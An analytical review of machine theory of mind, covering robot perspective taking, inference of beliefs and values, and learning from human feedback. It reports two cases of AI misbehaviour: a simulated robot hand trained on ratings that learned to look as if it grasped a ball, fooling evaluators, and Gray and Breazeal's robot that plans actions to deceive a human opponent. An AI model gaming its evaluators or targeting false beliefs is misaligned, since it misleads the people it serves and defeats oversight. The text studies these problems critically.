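Ros, Sisbot and colleagues (2010) argued in *Solving Ambiguities with Perspective Taking* that people often don't notice when they are being ambiguous, and that a robot that constantly asked for clarification would be tedious. Their robot therefore tries to resolve the ambiguity itself first. When someone asks for "the ball", it lists the possible balls and removes any that the person can't see. If several remain, it looks for a distinguishing feature, such as colour or position from the person's point of view,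 and asks about that. The researchers tested six situations in simulation and two of them on the humanoid robot HRP-2, and reported that the robot resolved the ambiguity in all of them. In a follow-up, *Which one?*, Ros, Lemaignan and colleagues (2010) added a structured store of knowledge about objects and tests on two physical robots.

Ros, Sisbot and colleagues cited Berlin's 2006 work as closely related but limited to visual perspective taking. Their robot rules out a ball that a person can't see, because the person probably isn't asking for it, whereas Leonardo considers including a button that a teacher can't see, because the teacher may still want it on. They differ because the teacher is teaching a general rule rather than referring to a particular object. A robot that had to handle both situations would need to work out which one it was in.

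Trafton and colleagues found that people who gave a robot an ambiguous request preferred it either to ask for clarification or to take their perspective and act appropriately, so users may accept either approach. A sensible compromise would be to ask only when a wrong guess would have serious consequences, but neither Leonardo's method nor the one Ros and colleagues tested on HRP-2 takes those consequences into account.

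### Learning from where teachers put things

Berlin's thesis also covers a later study of the cues that teachers give without being asked. He put 72 people into pairs, each with a teacher and a learner who were not allowed to talk. The learner had a picture of a figure to build from coloured blocks, but only the teacher knew the rule about which blocks to use. The rule for a sailboat allowed only red and blue blocks, and the rule for a truck required all the triangles and no squares.

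Teachers nodded, tapped blocks and wagged their fingers, but one of the most consistent cues was where they moved the blocks. When a teacher moved a block at least 20 centimetres closer to the learner, the rule favoured that block 83% of the time and forbade it 5% of the time. When a teacher moved a block within five seconds of the learner moving it, the block was forbidden 68% of the time. Berlin calls this use of space to direct a learner's attention "spatial scaffolding". Breazeal and Berlin (2008), in *Spatial Scaffolding for Sociable Robot Learning*, and Berlin, Breazeal and Chao (2008), in *Spatial Scaffolding Cues for Interactive Robot Learning*, presented such cues as simple and highly reliable.

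Berlin then had the robot learn from recordings of the sessions, using only the teacher's block movements and their timing. The robot kept a running estimate of whether each colour and shape was good or bad. Berlin developed the software on six sessions and tested it on the other 30. For the sailboat, the robot identified both parts of the rule (use red and blue, avoid green and yellow) in 21 sessions, and the human learners did so in 26. For the truck, the robot identified both parts in ten sessions and the humans in four, though the humans got at least one part right more often (in 26 sessions, compared with 20 for the robot).

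The truck result doesn't mean that the robot learned better than the people. The robot only had to rank triangles highest and squares lowest, while the people wrote down the rule in their own words. It also considered only rules based on colour alone or shape alone. Its estimates of each cue's reliability came from statistics that Berlin had measured on the test sessions, which probably helped it a little.

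In four of the truck sessions, the teacher misread the instructions and taught that all rectangles were forbidden, not just squares. Both the human learner and the robot learned the rule the teacher taught. The robot did this without estimating what the teacher believed, which suggests that simple cues can sometimes replace a more elaborate model. Such cues wouldn't have helped in the button lesson, because teachers can't draw attention to a button they don't know is there.

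## Does modelling beliefs help a machine infer what people value?

An observer can infer a person's goal from an action only by also considering what the person believes. In the snack-box tasks, someone who reached for box A after the swap wanted cookies if they had missed the swap, and chips if they had seen it. Beliefs matter in the same way for value inference, which means using behaviour or feedback to estimate what a person cares about in general, not just their goal in one task. A machine that gets people's beliefs wrong can get their values wrong too, and watching them for longer may only make it more confident in its mistake.

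### How much a belief can change the answer

Some made-up numbers show how large the effect can be. (They illustrate the reasoning and don't come from the group's experiments.) Box A used to hold cookies and now holds chips, and box B is the other way round. Suppose that people are equally likely to want either snack, and that 90% of the time they reach for the box they think holds the one they want. Someone reaches for box A. An observer can estimate the probability of each goal g, given the action a, by averaging over the beliefs b that the person might hold:

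P(g|a) ∝ P(g) Σb P(b) P(a|g, b)

An observer who ignores beliefs assumes that the person knows what is in the box now, and so puts the probability that the person wants cookies at 10%. An observer who is sure the person missed the swap puts it at 90%. An observer who thinks there is a 30% chance that the person saw the swap should expect someone who wants cookies to reach for box A with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and someone who wants chips to do so with probability 0.34. This observer should therefore put the probability that the person wants cookies at 66%.

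If a robot is 90% sure that the person wants the cookies, it might reasonably hand them over. At 66%, it would be wrong one time in three, so it may do better to ask. If the person is equally likely to have seen or missed the swap, the reach provides no evidence about their goal.

Leonardo can't represent the 66% case, because its visibility filter has to treat the swap as definitely seen or unseen. This works when the person has left the room, but not when they may have glanced back through the doorway.

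An observer can also infer beliefs from goals. If it knows that this person chooses cookies 80% of the time, seeing them reach for box A should raise its confidence that the person did not see the swap from 70% to about 87%. In the snack tasks, Leonardo estimated beliefs only from what the person could see.

### From goals to preferences

Machine learning researchers took a different approach, inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000. An algorithm uses a person's observed behaviour to find a reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) under which that behaviour makes sense. The method usually assumes that the person acts optimally apart from random slips, but a false belief pushes the person the same way every time. If the cookie-lover in the example tried box A on three separate days without learning of the swap, the observer that ignores beliefs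 would lower its estimate for cookies from 10% to about 0.1%.

The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum treated understanding an action as planning in reverse, and in 2011 they gave the name "Bayesian theory of mind" to a model that attributes beliefs and desires together. The observer in this model assumes that people plan sensibly given what they believe and want, and works out which combinations of beliefs and desires would probably have produced the action. It keeps every combination and gives each a probability, whereas Leonardo settled on a single answer.

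Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, applied this kind of reasoning to preferences. They simulated a person walking around a grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. The person chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(α × expected utility), where α sets how reliably they pick the best option. They calculate expected utility from possibly false beliefs about the restaurants. The algorithm uses the route to infer the person's preferences, beliefs and biases jointly.

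In one example, a person takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. An observer who assumes that the person knew the shop was closed has to attribute the detour to chance, or to a wish to avoid a tempting doughnut shop on the shorter route. Evans and colleagues' algorithm also allows for the possibility that the person wanted noodles and thought the shop was open. The route is good evidence of a taste for noodles if the person was confident that the shop was open, but otherwise it is equally likely however much the person likes noodles.

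The researchers asked 40 people to explain the same detour in their own words, without telling them what the walker knew. The algorithm and the people agreed on the three most plausible types of explanation, and false beliefs and preferences ranked above attempts to resist temptation. As with Leonardo's block puzzles, this shows that the software reasons somewhat like people, but not necessarily that it reasons correctly. Evans and colleagues acknowledged this and called for other ways to evaluate such algorithms.

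### Why behaviour is not enough

Adding beliefs to the model makes the inference more accurate if the model is right, but it also gives the observer more ways to explain any action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone which explanation is correct. They model a person as a reward function R (what the person wants) and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π (what the person does in each situation), and any pair that satisfies p(R) = π fits it perfectly.

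Any reward function can explain any behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. A person reaching for box A might be perfectly rational and value reaching for box A for its own sake. They might also hate doing it and reliably choose the worst option available, or want nothing at all and simply move that way. These explanations are absurd, but further observation can't rule them out because they all predict the same behaviour.

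Scientists usually deal with surplus explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here, because the absurd explanations are among the simplest. They don't have to describe human biases, which are complicated. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also gives an explanation about as simple as the sensible one, with every preference turned upside down. (Simplicity here means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, which depends on the programming language, so the argument applies to "reasonable" languages and not to every conceivable one.)

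The observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about how people's wants relate to their actions that the observer can't deduce from behaviour. Leonardo's programmers, for example, assumed that people believe what they see, keep believing it until they see otherwise, and act to get what they want in roughly the way the robot would. Knowing who saw the swap is useful only because of these assumptions. Any system that infers goals has to assume something similar, so the theorem doesn't count against Leonardo's design in particular. It does mean that the assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the data, and that if they are wrong, more data may not reveal it.

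People evidently rely on some such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. One assumption they may share is the self-as-simulator principle, which holds that other people work the same way I do, except that they have seen different things.

### When people judge an AI's behaviour

Beliefs also matter when people teach a machine by rating it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people evaluate a system's behaviour and developers train the system to earn better evaluations. In an early example from 2017, evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but this looked like a grasp, so the evaluators approved it and the system learned the wrong behaviour.

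*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator thought had happened. If the evaluator believed that the hand had grasped the ball, their approval shows that people value grasping, and the system can use this even though no grasp took place. Leonardo interpreted the half-finished button lesson in much the same way.

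Their mathematics describes events by features, such as "the ball was grasped", and gives each feature i a value ri:

feedback = Σi (amount of feature i the evaluator believes was present) × ri

true value = Σi (amount of feature i actually present) × ri

If the learner knows the beliefs, it can use the feedback to estimate the values ri. It can then apply those values to what really happened, so the hand in front of the ball scores nothing for grasping.

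This fails for anything the evaluators never notice. Suppose the hand also scratches the table, always out of shot. The evaluators would give the same feedback whether they hated scratches or didn't care, so the learner could never find out which. Lang and Forré call what remains undetermined the "ambiguity". They prove that it disappears if the evaluators' beliefs, across everything they observe, are varied enough to reconstruct every combination of features that can really occur. So evaluators can be wrong quite often, as long as they sometimes recognize each kind of problem and the learner knows what they believed each time.

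Knowing what the evaluators believed is the difficult part, and Lang and Forré's suggestions for doing so are untested. The simplest, which resembles Leonardo's second belief system, is to take the AI model that interprets what really happened and run it on only what the evaluator saw. This works only if the model can't learn more from the same video than a person can. When it can, they suggest instructing the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version that might miss the same things people do. They call this "the most speculative part" of their proposal.

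The similar ideas probably developed independently. Evans and colleagues don't cite the Leonardo papers, and neither Armstrong and Mindermann nor Lang and Forré mention them when they review earlier work.

Newer tests of machine theory of mind cover more of what people do. *Mind the Motions* (2025) is a benchmark based on everyday body language, and the household robots in *MindHelper* and in Kolb and colleagues' work, both from 2026, must track a person's beliefs during a task. To infer values, though, a machine must also use those beliefs to correctly infer what the person wants. The two-actor snack task tested this, because two people made the same movement for different reasons. In a similar test for a system that learns from ratings, two evaluators would approve the same video, but the camera angle would have fooled one of them. The test would check whether the system drew different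 conclusions from the two approvals.

### How far Leonardo's approach could go

Leonardo chose among goals that its programmers had stored as schemas, so it could never discover that someone wanted something the programmers hadn't thought of. In its lessons it could form new goals, such as turning on every button, but only by combining features it already had. Every method here has some version of this limit. Evans and colleagues' algorithm considers only a handful of restaurants, and Lang and Forré need a set of features rich enough to express what the evaluator cares about. They hope the internal representations of large AI models will supply such a set, which would be far larger than anyone could write by hand.

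A robot that could recognise more goals could still miss the difference between what people try to get and what they value. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A helpful robot with Leonardo's software would work out that this person wants a cigarette and fetch one. But goals are still evidence about values if the observer also models temptation. Evans and colleagues gave their algorithm three episodes in which someone ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. The person gave in to the doughnuts when passing close by but once took a detour to avoid them, so the algorithm estimated a 59% probability that they really preferred the café.

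Of 50 people shown the same episodes, 54% agreed. That is too close to an even split to show which answer people favour, but it does show that many people don't simply count visits. The paper gives a margin of 7 percentage points, which looks like one standard error, so the usual 95% margin would be about 14.

The group also assumed that teachers were sincere. If a teacher deliberately left a button out of view to mislead the robot, Leonardo would treat the omission as an oversight. Assuming sincerity is reasonable for a household robot learning from its owner. Asking the teacher to settle a conflict catches some honest errors, but a liar can answer falsely. To guard against deception, a robot would need to consider what the teacher wants it to believe.

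The self-as-simulator principle causes a more basic difficulty, because a robot that models people on itself will misread them where they differ from it. Gray and Breazeal accepted in 2014 that their robot couldn't model mental states outside its own repertoire, but argued that inferring such states wouldn't be directly useful, since the robot's behaviour gives them no meaning. That is reasonable for a robot choosing among actions it already has, but less convincing for value inference. A robot that can't feel embarrassed still needs to know that a person would rather not have help in front of guests. It could learn this from feedback, but it would need a concept it didn't get by examining itself.

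### Using the same model to mislead people

Jesse Gray's doctoral thesis, *Reusing a robot's behavioral mechanisms to model and manipulate human mental states* (2010), which Breazeal supervised, used the robot's model of people to change their beliefs as well as understand them. It describes a competition between teams in which a robot has to deceive its opponents and secretly pass information to its teammates. Gray and Breazeal presented a study of such a robot at a conference in 2012 and published a fuller account in 2014.

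The study used a game in which a robot and a person each have a football and a cylinder, and each carries one object to a goal area. The person wins if the two objects match, and the robot wins if they differ. Dividers hide the objects and the goal areas, but the players can see each other on the way between them. The robot goes first, so a person who sees what it is carrying can win by choosing the same object.

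The programmers gave the robot goals about the person's beliefs as well as about the objects. To plan, the software makes a copy of the robot, disconnected from the real sensors and motors, and runs it faster than real time. The copy tries sequences of actions in a virtual room while the software estimates what the person would see and believe at each step. The software abandons any sequence that reveals something the robot is supposed to hide, and stops when it finds one that meets all the goals. When the robot was told to get the cylinder to its goal area while the person saw only the football, it carried the football openly in one hand and held the cylinder behind its back in the other.

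Gray and Breazeal tested the result online with 113 people, who watched a video of the robot's turn from the human player's position. Each person saw one of three versions, then chose an object to play and said whether they would want the robot on their team in future games.

| What the robot did with the cylinder | Chose football | Chose cylinder | No preference | Wanted the robot as a teammate |
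|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hid it and showed the football | 31 | 7 | 3 | 10 of 41 |
| Hid it | 11 | 14 | 12 | 21 of 37 |
| Carried it openly | 3 | 31 | 1 | 9 of 35 |

The decoy fooled 31 of 41 people, who would have lost the game. The researchers then showed this group the same turn from an angle that revealed the hidden cylinder. The number who wanted the robot as a teammate rose from 10 to 26. People also rated it higher as a potential partner and were more inclined to say it cared about winning. Among people who had seen the robot hide the cylinder without a decoy, the number who wanted it as a teammate rose only from 21 to 23, so just watching a second video probably doesn't explain the change.

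Only 18 of the 41 switched to the cylinder or stayed with it after seeing the trick, and 15 had no preference. Three of those 15 now thought the robot so devious that they couldn't guess which object it would play. Participants weren't asked whether they would trust the robot at home, which is very different from wanting a good bluffer on their side in a game. Since everyone in a group watched the same recording, the results show that these particular performances worked, but not how reliably the robot could produce new ones.

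Gray and Breazeal said they hadn't set out to build deceptive robots. They argued that choosing actions for their effect on someone's beliefs is communication when the two sides share a goal and deception when they don't. The same software could correct the mistaken beliefs of a person who had too much to keep track of. In the conference version, they suggested a search-and-rescue robot that makes sure its teammates notice which rooms it has searched. They chose a competitive game because it exercised the whole system in a simple setting. In most cooperative tasks they could easily stage, a robot could manage by just speaking or pointing.

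Breazeal's group later built a cooperative example that used probabilities, which Leonardo's belief filter had not. Jin Joo Lee developed the approach in a doctoral thesis under Breazeal, *A Bayesian theory of mind approach to nonverbal communication for human-robot interactions* (2017), which concerns how storytellers judge whether a listener is paying attention. According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), a storyteller prompts the listener by changing rhythm or gaze direction, and the listener responds with a nod or an "uh-huh". Lee's *Artificial listener with social intelligence* project page adds that storytellers give stronger cues when they think they are losing the listener. The robot listener uses these cues to estimate what the storyteller believes about its attention, then chooses responses to change that belief.

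In an experiment where children told stories to robots, Lee, Sha and Breazeal (2019) found that a robot using this model conveyed attention better than robots using simpler signalling methods. This is useful if the robot is following the story, but otherwise the same responses would give the child a false impression.

Gray and Breazeal are right that the mechanism serves cooperation equally well, but this is also the reason for concern. Their planner takes a belief as its target and searches for actions that will produce it, without favouring true beliefs over false ones. Leonardo helped people get their snacks because its programmers had separately given it the goal of helping. A more accurate model of the person would have made Leonardo better at helping and the game-playing robot better at winning, so understanding a person doesn't by itself make a machine act in that person's interest.
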